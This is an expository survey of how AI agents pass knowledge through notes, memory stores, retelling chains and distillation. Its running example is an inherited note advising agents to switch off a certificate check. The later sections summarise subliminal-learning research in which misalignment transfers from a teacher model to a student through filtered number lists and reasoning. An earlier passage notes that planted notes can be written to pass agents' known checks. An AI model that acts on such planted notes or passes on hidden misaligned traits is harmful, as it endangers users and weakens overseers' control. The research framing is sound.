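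A majority among inherited notes can also be misleading. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* explains that majorities are reliable when people form their opinions independently, and that following the majority destroys this independence. Twelve notes recommending that agents turn off the certificate check may all be copies of one note. A successor should give little weight to the number of notes and instead count the separate experiences behind them, which requires knowing where each note came from.

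Prestige copying means following people whom others respect or copy. *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige in an online social learning task* describes an online quiz in which people could copy other players' answers. In 16 of the 20 groups where players could see signs of success, one player was copied more than ten times. Players who copied more scored higher when they could see signs of success, but evidence of a benefit was weak when they could not. Prestige was useful because it reflected knowledge of the quiz subject.

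In a memory store, prestige copying might mean loading a skill that many agents have loaded, or using notes by the most capable model. This preserves errors when the source earned its reputation on a different kind of work. An agent with an excellent record of passing tests, for example, may be a poor guide to security. It also preserves errors when a skill's popularity leads more agents to choose it, for example if the software ranks skills by past use and agents choose from the top of the list. Because many successors follow the same source, a single mistake by a respected agent can spread further than a mistake that a majority would have outvoted.

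### Cultural accumulation in reinforcement learning

In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested whether artificial agents could build on earlier generations in this way. Their agents were small neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards for its actions. The tasks were guessing a hidden sequence of digits, visiting coloured goals on a grid in the right order, and finding a short route between cities.

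In the in-context version, the network's weights stayed fixed after initial training, and an agent learned by updating its internal state over several attempts. Its chance of seeing a member of the previous generation at any moment fell from 100% on the first attempt to 0% on the last. With four attempts, the chances were 100%, 67%, 33% and 0%. For the next generation, the researchers reset the internal state and let the new agents watch the old ones.

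In the in-weights version, each generation was a whole training run. A new network started from random weights and trained in a world where it could watch its predecessor, again less and less often. The agents earned rewards only for doing the task, not for imitating, so they had to learn how much to copy.

Both versions improved over generations and outperformed agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime. On the digit task, in-weights agents needed one generation of inheritance to beat a single agent trained for the length of five generations. On the route task they needed two, and later generations brought smaller gains.

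How much agents copied or explored depended on how good their first teachers were. Before the in-context tests, the researchers trained agents alongside an artificial expert whose errors they could control. On the digit task, agents trained with a nearly perfect expert later accumulated less knowledge, which Cook and colleagues attribute to relying too much on copying. Agents trained with a very unreliable expert never learned to learn from others. The best expert for the navigation task was more accurate than the best one for the digit task, though still imperfect, perhaps because following another agent around was harder to learn.

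Some of the in-weights gain may have come from starting again. A network trained for a long time can settle too early on a poor approach, and resetting some of its layers helped even without inheritance. Combining resets with inheritance worked best. The experiments also had two advantages that a memory store usually lacks. The reward was exact and immediate, and in the navigation task the researchers automatically chose the best member of each generation for the next one to watch.

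AgentGA applies a similar idea to language-model agents, though its gain over fresh starts was too uncertain to rule out chance.

### Where the analogy fails

In these models, individual learning corrects a population's errors because learners get their information from the environment. A successor that runs on the same AI model as its predecessor may share its blind spots, and could write the same bad note without reading the first one. Learning afresh is a check only if the successor uses a new source of information, such as the payment company's documentation, a different kind of test or a person who knows the system.

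The models also treat copying and learning as separate acts, but a language model that has read a note cannot easily set it aside, because of experience-following. To get an independent answer, a successor should therefore attempt the task before reading the note, or have another agent without access to the note attempt it.

An agent cannot test some notes before it has to act on them. It cannot take back a payment sent to the wrong account, and a trial on a test server may miss the difference from the live system that makes the advice dangerous. Feedback can also come too late. A customer may discover a fraudulent charge a month after the agent's session ended, and nobody may trace the charge back to the note.

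Rogers's animals suffer from their own mistakes, so natural selection limits blind copying. An AI agent that exposes customers' card details, however, may still receive a high score for finishing quickly. Unless its evaluator counts the harm to customers, selection will favour copying well past the point where it is worthwhile.

### When to check an inherited note

A successor can compare the expected costs of following a note, checking it first and learning afresh. Let q be the chance that the note is wrong for the present task, H the harm from acting on it if it is, and k the cost of a check. A check catches a wrong note with probability d. F is the full cost of learning afresh, including the expected harm from mistakes the agent might make on its own. If the agent learns afresh whenever a check fails, the expected costs are:

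- following the note: qH;
- checking it first: k + q(1 − d)H + qdF;
- learning afresh: F.

Checking is therefore better than following when

k < qd(H − F).

If the check is perfect and learning afresh costs little compared with the harm, this simplifies to k < qH, so the successor should check when the check costs less than the chance of error times the harm. The formula assumes that a check never rejects a correct note. If it rejects one with probability f, the cost of checking rises by (1 − q)fF.

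The figures in this table are invented, but they show how the best choice changes.

| Note | q | H | k | d | F | Follow | Check first | Learn afresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which folder new tests belong in | 10% | £1 | £0.50 | 100% | £0.80 | £0.10 | £0.58 | £0.80 |
| The simulated payment server fails if two tests use it at once | 20% | £20 | £0.50 | 90% | £5 | £4.00 | £1.80 | £5.00 |
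| Turn off the certificate check, read while working on the payment program | 20% | £20,000 | £10 | 90% | £50 | £4,000 | £419 | £50 |

The successor should follow the note about the folder, check the one about the server, and disregard the one about certificates. Even after a good check, following the certificate note would leave a 2% chance of a £20,000 loss, which far outweighs the cost of finding the real cause of the failed connection.

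The choice of check matters as much as the decision to make one. The payment program's ordinary tests would catch nothing, because they pass even with the certificate check turned off. Relying on them would mean d = 0 and a cost of £4,010, which is £10 more than following the note blindly. Testing the program by connecting it to an impersonating server would give a much higher d. For planted content, d may be lower than usual, because an attacker can write a note to pass the checks that agents are known to make.

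The chance of error, q, is the hardest figure to estimate. The average for the whole store can be far too low, because a shared bias may concentrate wrong notes in one subject. Age matters too. If a note had a chance q<sub>0</sub> of being wrong when its author wrote it, and each week brings a chance u of a change that makes it wrong, then after t weeks

q = 1 − (1 − q<sub>0</sub>)(1 − u)<sup>t</sup>.

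With q<sub>0</sub> = 5% and u = 2%, this is 22% after ten weeks and 67% after a year. A successor that knows which version of the software the note describes can do better than this average by checking whether the software is still on that version.

The calculation so far counts only one successor, for which checking the note about the folder costs more than it saves. If 20 successors will read the note, the total expected harm from following it is £2, while a single check and any correction would cost £0.58. That saving depends on one agent doing the check and recording the result in the store, with the date and the version it tested. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* reviews economic models in which people explore too little because they can wait for others' discoveries, although experiments have given mixed results. Successors that each minimise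 their own costs would leave the check to one another, so the developer has to assign it.

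## Predicting what many rounds of copying do to a memory

In 1932 the psychologist Frederic Bartlett described experiments in which one person studied a story or a picture and reproduced it from memory, the next person studied that reproduction, and so on down a chain. As Smith (2025) recounts in *Iterated Learning*, Bartlett used this method, which he called serial reproduction, to study what memory leaves out and what it adds. The stories became shorter and more conventional. AI agents form the same kind of chain when each one rewrites the previous agent's notes.

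In the late 1990s the linguist Simon Kirby began studying language in a similar way, with simulated learners. Each learner inferred a grammar from some of its predecessor's sentences, then produced sentences for the next learner. Researchers call this iterated learning, meaning learning from someone who learned in the same way. A learner sees only part of the language, so a rule that covers many cases is more likely to be passed on than an exception the learner may never see. The same probably happens with agents' notes. A successor can infer "turn off the certificate check" from a single example, but it needs several to infer the conditions that make the advice safe.

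### Why a chain returns to its learners' prior

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends up. Their learners follow Bayes' rule. If h is a hypothesis and d is the data a learner receives, then

P(h|d) = P(d|h)P(h) / P(d).

The prior, P(h), is the probability that the learner gives to hypothesis h before seeing any data, and the posterior, P(h|d), is the probability it gives to h after seeing data d. The prior covers everything that makes a hypothesis easy or hard to adopt. For a language model, that would include its training and its prompt.

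Each learner samples from its posterior, so it adopts a hypothesis with a 30% posterior 30% of the time. It then produces data from that hypothesis for the next learner. The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose that in some generation the chance that a learner holds each hypothesis h equals the prior, P(h).
2. The data it leaves then has probability P(d) = Σ<sub>h</sub> P(d|h)P(h).
3. The next learner adopts h with probability Σ<sub>d</sub> P(h|d)P(d).
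4. By Bayes' rule, P(h|d)P(d) = P(d|h)P(h), so this sum equals P(h) Σ<sub>d</sub> P(d|h). The probabilities of all possible data add up to 1, which leaves P(h).

Once the distribution of hypotheses in a chain matches the prior, it therefore stays there. If every hypothesis can eventually give way to every other, a standard theorem guarantees that the chain will approach the prior from any starting point. The first generation's knowledge makes no difference in the long run, because it enters the chain only once, while the prior affects every step. The exception is perfect copying, which preserves the first hypothesis forever.

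For the certificate note, suppose hypothesis A is that turning off the check is safe everywhere, and hypothesis B is that it is safe only on the local test server. B is true, but the agents find the simpler rule more natural, so they give A a prior of 0.7 and B a prior of 0.3. The first agent gets one signal from the project that points to the truth 90% of the time. It adopts A or B, then leaves its successor one signal that points to the adopted hypothesis 90% of the time. Later agents never see the project.

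After a signal for B, an agent adopts A with probability

(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.21,

and after a signal for A the same calculation gives 0.95. The first agent therefore adopts A with probability 0.9 × 0.21 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.28.

| Generation | Chance of believing A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.70 |
| Limit | 0.70 |

With two hypotheses, two numbers determine the whole course. Let u be the chance that an agent adopts A when its predecessor held B, and v the chance that it adopts B when its predecessor held A. The chance of A settles at

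u / (u + v),

and the distance from that limit shrinks by a factor of 1 − u − v each generation. Here u is 0.28 and v is 0.12, so the limit is 0.70 and the factor is 0.60.

Clearer signals slow this drift but don't change where it ends. If signals are right 99% of the time, the chance of A is 0.15 after five generations and 0.64 after fifty, and it keeps rising toward 0.70. At that limit, about 70% of lineages hold A at any moment, though each lineage keeps switching between A and B. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) applies the same theory to model collapse, the decline of models trained on their own output.

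### How a weak preference becomes universal

The outcome changes if each agent picks the hypothesis with the higher posterior. With signals that are 90% reliable, a signal for B outweighs the prior, so every agent believes whatever its signal indicates. Errors in each direction are equally likely, and the chance that an agent believes A rises from 0.10 in the first generation to 0.34 in the fifth and 0.5 in the limit. The chain still eventually loses all information about the truth, but its long-run result no longer depends on the prior.

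When signals are 60% reliable, an agent that receives a signal for B still gives A a 61% probability, so every agent picks A from the first generation onwards. This happens whenever the signals' reliability is below the prior for A. At 60% reliability, a prior of 0.61 therefore produces the same unanimity as a prior of 0.99.

Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007) showed in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* that cultural transmission can magnify weak biases. According to *Simplicity and Specificity in Language*, the strength of a learning bias may even be unrelated to how widespread its effect becomes. So a developer who finds the same mistake in every lineage of agents cannot conclude that the model is strongly biased toward it. If the notes are vague enough, a slight bias is sufficient to produce the mistake, and a test of one hand-over may not detect that bias.

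It is unclear which of these cases describes a language model. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) presents a method for telling whether a model's decisions are random or deterministic. This matters because researchers use chains to measure a model's prior, and a chain is guaranteed to settle on the prior only if the model samples. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each word is, but a model that always picks the most likely next word does not necessarily pick the most likely hypothesis. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), Geng, Mohamed and colleagues had models rephrase sentences repeatedly. Some chains ended in a small set of recurring sentences, while others were still producing new ones when the experiment stopped. Temperature and the first sentence both affected how varied the output became.

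### Cultural attraction and lost skills

A chain can move in a predictable direction even if people do not follow Bayes' rule. The anthropologist Dan Sperber proposed that ideas and practices stay recognisable because people reconstruct them in similar ways. A folktale may change at every telling and still return to a familiar version, which he calls a cultural attractor. Claidière and Sperber (2024) explain in *Cultural Attractors* that a tradition can therefore remain stable even if nobody copies it faithfully. *Cultural evolution and cultural attraction* (Acerbi, 2025) likewise describes culture as something people continually reconstruct.

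An attractor can also lead lineages to the same note without any copying between them. If ten teams start with different notes about failed connections, and after many rewrites all ten notes recommend turning off the certificate check, their agreement may only reflect what the model tends to write on the subject.

Chains can also lose ability without moving towards any particular belief. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich published a model of how a small population loses a skill even though everyone copies its best practitioner. He applied it to Tasmania, where the range of tools appears to have shrunk after rising seas cut the island off from Australia. In the model, a typical copy falls short of the original by α, but copies vary with a spread β, so a few learners surpass the person they imitate. If N people all copy the best of the previous generation, average skill changes each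 generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Skill grows only if N is larger than e<sup>α/β − 0.577</sup>. With α = 3β, that requires at least 12 learners. A chain with one learner per generation loses 2.42β per generation, while a population of 20 gains 0.57β. Archaeologists dispute whether population size explains the Tasmanian record, but this calculation doesn't depend on that case.

For agents, N is the number of separate attempts from which a successor can choose the best. A developer can prevent a loss that would be inevitable in a single line of agents by running several successors at each step and keeping the best result. This works only if the attempts differ and a score identifies the best one.

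### Transmission chains with language models

Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield applied Bartlett's method to a language model in 2023. When ChatGPT retold stories down a chain, it favoured some of the same content as people do, including negative and threatening events and details that fit gender stereotypes. *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a preliminary experiment in which a story passed through 50 agents. The story changed in bursts separated by quiet periods. The word "magic" lasted almost to the end, while "learn" disappeared after a few generations. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Perez, Kovač and colleagues compared single retellings with longer chains to look for attractors, because a change too small to notice in one retelling can build up over many.

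In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran much longer chains, 100 of them with 100 steps each, and counted how much of the information survived. They wrote a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and marked 26 pieces of information in it. Each agent, always Gemini 3.0 Flash, received the previous agent's text and an instruction to share the important parts with the next one.

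On average, 8.8 of the 26 items survived all 100 steps. Almost all of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the texts stayed at about nine items. If the same total loss had come from a constant risk at each step, about 21 items would have remained after step 20. The results fit selective loss better than loss at a constant rate, since the model soon dropped what it tends to drop and then kept the rest.

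| Kind of information | Share left after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Place name | 100% |
| Organisation | 50% |
| Dates | 35% |
| Vote count | 30% |
| Percentages, quotations, claims, hedges and durations | Under 25% each |

Hedges, such as the warning that the budget was "likely to increase", had a half-life of one step. The remaining text, about 50 words long, gave the story's location and subject but little information about how anyone knew it. The instruction to share the important parts encourages summarising, so a developer who asks for complete copies should expect to lose less.

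In a second experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara started from ten short texts that made the same factual claims about artificial sweeteners but ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain, scoring between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness. After 100 steps, all ten had moved to about 4.4. The originally confident texts averaged 4.54 and the originally hesitant ones 4.29, so the difference had almost disappeared. A successor that reads a much-rewritten note therefore cannot tell from its tone how sure the first author was.

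A third text set out three views on how organisations should handle personal data. The final copies kept fewer than one of the three views on average, and only 59% still acknowledged that each approach had drawbacks. Human readers in these experiments rated the copied texts as more credible and polished than the originals, although they recalled fewer facts from them. A developer reading old notes could similarly mistake degraded notes for reliable ones. These results come from one model and a handful of source texts, so the survival rates may not apply to other models or to technical notes.

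Instructions affect how fast a text changes. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeated an earlier telephone game with 15 agents, in which messages had stayed close to the original. When the researchers removed an instruction to be accurate, the messages lost their meaning significantly faster. They treat the earlier result as an artefact of the prompt because they want to know what agents do without such an instruction. For developers, the same comparison suggests that it is worth asking agents to be accurate.

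The decline that Zhang, Lin and colleagues found under repeated rewriting does not always occur, at least when only recall is tested. In *Can an LLM dream?*, a model rewrote an agent's text memory every night for ten nights. Recall stayed between 59% and 89%, whether the questions concerned material from the night before or from ten nights earlier. The rewrites removed about 52 details from the average memory but never a whole item.

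### What fresh evidence can and cannot do

A chain of retellings has no contact with the outside world, but most agents do. For example, a successor that inherits a note about the payment program can also look at the program. The table extends the two-hypothesis example to cover this. The priors and 90% signals are the same, and agents still sample from their posteriors. Only the information each generation receives is different.

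| What each agent receives | Chance of believing A after five generations | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| One signal from its predecessor | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| The first agent's signal, preserved unchanged | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| One new signal from the project and nothing else | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| One signal from its predecessor and one new signal | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| One new signal and all the earlier ones | 0.02 | 0 |

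New evidence keeps the chain from returning to its prior, but inheriting a predecessor's conclusion adds nothing to that evidence. The agents in the fourth row do slightly worse than agents that inherit nothing, because they treat the predecessor's signal as if it came from the project, when it reflects a guess already influenced by the predecessor's prior.

Knowledge accumulates in the last row because each agent can combine all the evidence so far. Agents could achieve the same by passing on their exact probabilities for each hypothesis, which summarize all the earlier signals. In *Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet*, Beppu and Griffiths (2009) found through mathematical analysis and experiments with people that knowledge could build up over generations when learners told one another how plausible each hypothesis was, but not when they only observed what earlier learners did.

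A successor can add to a note that records "safe only on the test server, confirmed in four tests" but not to one that records only the conclusion. Hedges and percentages were among the first details lost in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, so software should copy the test counts forward unchanged.

### Writing from the record instead of the last note

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Yibo Liu, 2026) tests these ideas on language-model agents that gather new evidence in every generation. Liu built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one, an agent faces two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and must discover that the lamps show how to set the dials and that pressing a button starts a countdown. Each attempt, or life, earns between zero and five marks. The starting situation changes between lives but the rules don't, so a successor can use a rule but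 not a memorised series of moves.

In the main condition, eight agents played one life each. Every agent after the first received only a 300-character note from its predecessor and wrote a new note based on that one and its own life. Liu compared this chain with a single agent that played all eight lives and remembered everything. The scores for both are averages over lives five to eight.

| Model | No inheritance | Chain of notes | One agent with its full history | Agent told the rules |
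|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 |

Every chain learned something, and on average the chains were still improving in the eighth generation instead of falling back to what an uninformed agent would do. But they learned slowly. For four of the six models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent in its fourth life, and for the other two, it did about as well as the single agent in an even earlier life. The notes were long enough to hold the answer, since Liu wrote each world's rules in at most 300 characters, and agents that read this version succeeded almost every time.

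Two further conditions showed where the knowledge went. These are the scores of GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten worlds where its chain had lost the most:

| What the playing agent receives | What the writer of the note could read | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note | The records of all earlier lives | 3.47 |
| The records of all earlier lives | No note | 4.29 |
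| Its own memory of all earlier lives | No note | 4.24 |

A new agent that read the full record did as well as the one that had lived through it, so changing agents caused no loss. Condensing the record into one note lowered the score by 0.82 marks. Writing each note from the previous note lowered it by another 1.82, or 70% of the total loss. That share was 82% for GPT-6 Astra but only 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, which also made poorer use of the full record.

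Liu chose these ten worlds because they had the largest losses, and some of those losses were probably bad luck that would not recur. The result for all 56 worlds is more reliable. Across all 56, letting the writer read the record raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score from 3.77 to 4.16, which recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks lost, or about 60%. The 95% interval for this gain is 0.15 to 0.64 marks.

Liu also graded the notes fact by fact. For GPT-6.1 Sol, a fact that was right in one note was right in the next 89% of the time, and a missing fact appeared in the next note 14% of the time. Put into the formula u/(u + v), these rates predict that the share of correct facts will settle at 0.14/(0.14 + 0.11), or 56%. The actual share levelled off at 50% by the fifth generation, slightly below the prediction, perhaps because some facts first appeared in a wrong form. The notes stalled at half of the rules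 because each new note kept most of the correct facts but added few of the missing ones.

Liu attributes the losses to rules that take several lives to discover. An agent that sees a lamp blink before its life ends does not know that the blink matters, so it leaves it out of the note. The next agent sees another part of the pattern and has nothing to compare it with. The results fit this explanation. GPT-6.1 Sol's chains lost only 0.03 marks in the 13 worlds it could solve within two lives, 0.62 in the 20 that took it three or four, and 1.01 in the rest. More capable models still lost knowledge, but in harder worlds.

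Changing the instructions helped little. On the ten worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.65 with the ordinary request, 1.98 when Liu asked it to revise the inherited note, and 1.57 when Liu asked it to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. Longer notes, of 1,500 characters, raised the score to 3.83, presumably because they had room for observations that nobody could yet explain. The telephone game with 15 agents suggests that instructions can help an agent preserve a text, but they cannot restore evidence that its predecessor left out.

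Keeping the original records therefore clearly helps, at least in these worlds. The agent that writes the next note must read them all, but successors can start work without doing so. The worlds are small and artificial, Liu worked alone and the code is not public, so the size of the benefit for real software projects is unknown. People may also lose less than models do when passing on what they have learned. In a 2021 experiment that inspired Liu's design, chains of eight people who left one another messages about unfamiliar video games learned about as fast as individuals who could play as long as they liked. But the human players did not face a new starting situation each time, which may have made the messages easier to use.

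### Alternating between model families

The theory so far assumes that all learners share one prior, but two families of models that take turns might have different ones. *When extremists win* (Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, 2017) reports that the preferences of such mixed learners don't average out. In its simulated chains, learners judged how often a grammatical rule applied. Half had a strong prior that it applied about 9% of the time, and half had a weak prior of about 67%. The average of the two is 38%, but the mixed chains settled at 27%.

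The learners with the weak prior shifted far more. They followed the rule 67% of the time among themselves but 36% in the mixed chain, while those with the strong prior went only from 9% to 17.5%. A second model family will therefore correct the first family's bias only if its own prior is strong enough. If its prior is weak, it will mostly repeat the first family's mistakes in different words.

Navarro and colleagues also describe a jury whose members can see how the previous juror voted. Going by the trial evidence alone, each juror gives the plaintiff a 60% chance of being right. Every juror heard the same trial, but each wrongly treats the previous vote as new evidence, which raises the chance of a vote for the plaintiff to 67%. Agents make the same mistake when they count a project's documentation and an inherited note based on it as separate support. Because the exaggeration comes from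 double counting, it could occur as easily in a chain of different models as in a chain of identical ones.

Experiments with real models give no reason to expect that variety alone will help. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), models translated texts back and forth between languages. Adding more languages or more models to the chain often increased the distortion. The distortion also depended on how similar the intermediate languages were to the original language and how common they were in the models' training data.

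Mixed chains behave differently when every agent can read the original source. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) measured how far agents moved from the view their model formed from the evidence alone. Slanted social-media comments shifted the agents that saw them, but later agents returned to their own reading of the evidence. Some models were four times as easy to sway as others, while the arrangement of the chain made no difference. Returning to the evidence limits how far an earlier agent's mistake can spread, but it also makes the answer depend largely on the last model's own bias. A developer who alternates model families should therefore give each model the source as well as the previous note.

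## Training a successor on its predecessor's outputs

A developer can train a successor on its predecessor's work instead of giving it notes to read. The usual method is distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's outputs. Developers use it mainly to make smaller, cheaper models that keep much of a larger model's ability. It is also a natural way to turn months of agents' records into a better agent.

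### How a note becomes part of the weights

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, picks one, and does the same for the next position. A student can learn either from the tokens the teacher picked or from the probabilities behind them. In the first case, training lowers

−Σ<sub>n</sub> ln p<sub>S</sub>(y<sub>n</sub>),

where y<sub>n</sub> is the nth token of the teacher's text and p<sub>S</sub>(y<sub>n</sub>) is the probability that the student gives it after reading everything before it. In the second case, training narrows the gap between the two models' probabilities at each position. A common measure of the gap is

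Σ<sub>v</sub> p<sub>T</sub>(v) ln(p<sub>T</sub>(v) / p<sub>S</sub>(v)),

where v runs through the vocabulary and p<sub>T</sub> is the teacher's probability. The sum is zero only when the two models agree exactly.

A teacher's probabilities give a student more information than its text does. Suppose a teacher describing what it did with a certificate check assigns 70% to "kept" and 30% to "disabled". About three records in ten will contain "disabled", and a filter can remove those. A student trained on the probabilities still receives the 30% in the other seven records. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) also studies a version in which the student writes the text and the teacher only supplies probabilities for it, so there is no teacher-written text to inspect.

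A developer might train a new coding agent on 10,000 session records, some from agents that had read the note about turning off the certificate check. Each record slightly changes millions of weights, and each weight reflects many records, so the developer can't delete a single entry to remove the note's influence and would have to retrain the model without the affected records. Researchers have methods for altering single facts in a model's weights, but a habit of switching off checks is not a single fact, and the developer would first have to know what to alter.

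### Owls in lists of numbers

The developer could try to solve this by removing every harmful record before training. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that this may not be enough. Their main experiment had four steps:

1. They instructed a model to love owls, which made it the teacher.
2. The teacher continued lists of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384".
3. A filter discarded every answer that did not fit a strict format, which left only numbers.
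4. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on these numbers and asked it about its favourite animal.

The student named owls far more often than before. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release on the journal version of the work, reports that students mentioned their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. This control group shows that training on numbers does not by itself produce the preference.

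Misalignment, a more worrying trait, passed to students in the same way. The researchers used a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, meaning that it gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. Its students also gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data. In a more realistic version of the experiment, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless. Students trained on this reasoning also became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

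Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning, the transfer of a trait through data unrelated in meaning to it. They looked for hidden references to the traits by reading many examples and by asking language models to classify the data, but neither method reliably found any. The trait did not transfer when they put the data in a model's prompt instead of training on it, so reading such a list does not affect a successor the way training on it does.

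Exactly what the student acquires is less clear. In the online discussion of the paper, a reader who repeated the owl experiment found that the student also answered "owl" more often when asked for its least favourite animal or for any three-letter word. Part of the effect may be a general tendency to write "owl". *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) makes the same point about studies that only count how often a word appears. The misalignment result is harder to explain this way, since harmful answers do not share one word.

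Some traits, such as a tendency to seek wealth, did not transfer at all. Others spread to similar traits, so a student of an owl-loving teacher could come to like other birds more. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that this spillover is widespread.

### Why a shared starting point matters

In the original experiments, training on numbers generated by a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed other copies of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5, a model from another company. The trait did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier model. The journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, therefore gives the condition for transmission as a teacher and student with the same or "behaviourally matched" base models.

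Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. The theorem applies when teacher and student start with the same weights. The teacher takes one small training step that lowers some loss, such as its error on the sentence "My favourite animal is the owl". The student then takes one small step to imitate the teacher on inputs of any kind. The theorem states that the student's step cannot point away from the teacher's, so to a first approximation it cannot raise the same loss for the student.

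The argument is short if the student minimises squared error. Let J be the matrix that gives the change in each output for a small change in each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. The student's step is proportional to J<sup>T</sup>JΔ, and its product with the teacher's step is

Δ<sup>T</sup>J<sup>T</sup>JΔ = |JΔ|<sup>2</sup> ≥ 0.

A model with two weights illustrates the intuition. It outputs w<sub>1</sub> on a number task and w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> on an owl task, so both tasks use the first weight. The teacher trains on the owl task, and each student then trains on the number task until its output matches the teacher's.

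| Model | w<sub>1</sub>, w<sub>2</sub> | Output on numbers | Output on owls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting point | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Student from the shared starting point, after training | 0.1, 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Student from another starting point, before training | 0.3, −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| The same student, after training | 0.1, −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The first student moves halfway to the teacher's output on owls without training on the owl task. The second matches the teacher equally well on numbers but moves further from it on owls. The guarantee is weak, because the theorem would still hold if the owl task used only w<sub>2</sub> and the first student learned nothing about owls.

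Cloud and colleagues also acknowledge that the theorem covers only a single small training step, while real training takes thousands. It assumes that the student learns from the teacher's full output probabilities and that the data is unfiltered, but their language-model experiments used sampled and filtered text. One of the researchers wrote that he would not have predicted the results from the theorem alone.

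Experiments support the idea of accidental links between unrelated abilities. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that transfer was stronger when teacher and student had the same random noise added to their weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect to a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to a model's internal activity that pushes it towards a trait. An instruction to love cats acts much like such a vector in the teacher, and training on numbers the teacher generated builds a similar vector in the student. Removing the student's vector removed nearly all of the effect.

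### The dispute over LoRA

Many developers do not adjust all of a model's weights when they train it further. They use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves each original weight matrix W<sub>0</sub> unchanged and adds a correction:

W = W<sub>0</sub> + (α/r)BA.

If W<sub>0</sub> has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, limits how many independent directions the correction can have, and α scales it. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, a correction of rank 8 has 64,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 16 million in the full matrix.

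Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They trained each student model on 10,000 number lists and varied the LoRA rank, which sets how many weights are added. With a Qwen teacher that had a preference for cats, the student mentioned cats in 9.5% of its answers before training, and afterwards in 10.7% at rank 2, 39.0% at rank 8 and 1.2% at rank 256. The rank that produced the strongest effect differed between animals, but the effect usually rose and then fell as the rank increased. It disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. Gemma 3 also acquired traits from its teacher, while Llama 3.1 showed almost no effect.

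The effect also depended heavily on the prompt. The students were trained with a standard opening instruction that named them as Qwen. The rank-8 student mentioned cats 39.0% of the time with that instruction and 2.6% of the time with an empty one. Most of the effect came from how the model processed the word "Qwen".

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) replied directly to Nief and colleagues in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, the size of each training step, for every rank, although low ranks need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each rank, the rise and fall with increasing rank became an almost steady fall. With 25,800 number lists, a student at rank 1 named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 different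 lists, the fully trained student and students at every rank tested acquired the trait strongly. Repeating 10,000 lists up to 40 times had a much weaker effect at high ranks.

Their explanation is that restricting a student, or giving it more varied data, favours simple changes over memorising each example, and that loving cats is a simple change that fits the teacher's numbers. Penalties that keep a student's weights close to their original values also strengthened transfer, though a developer might have expected them to keep unwanted traits out.

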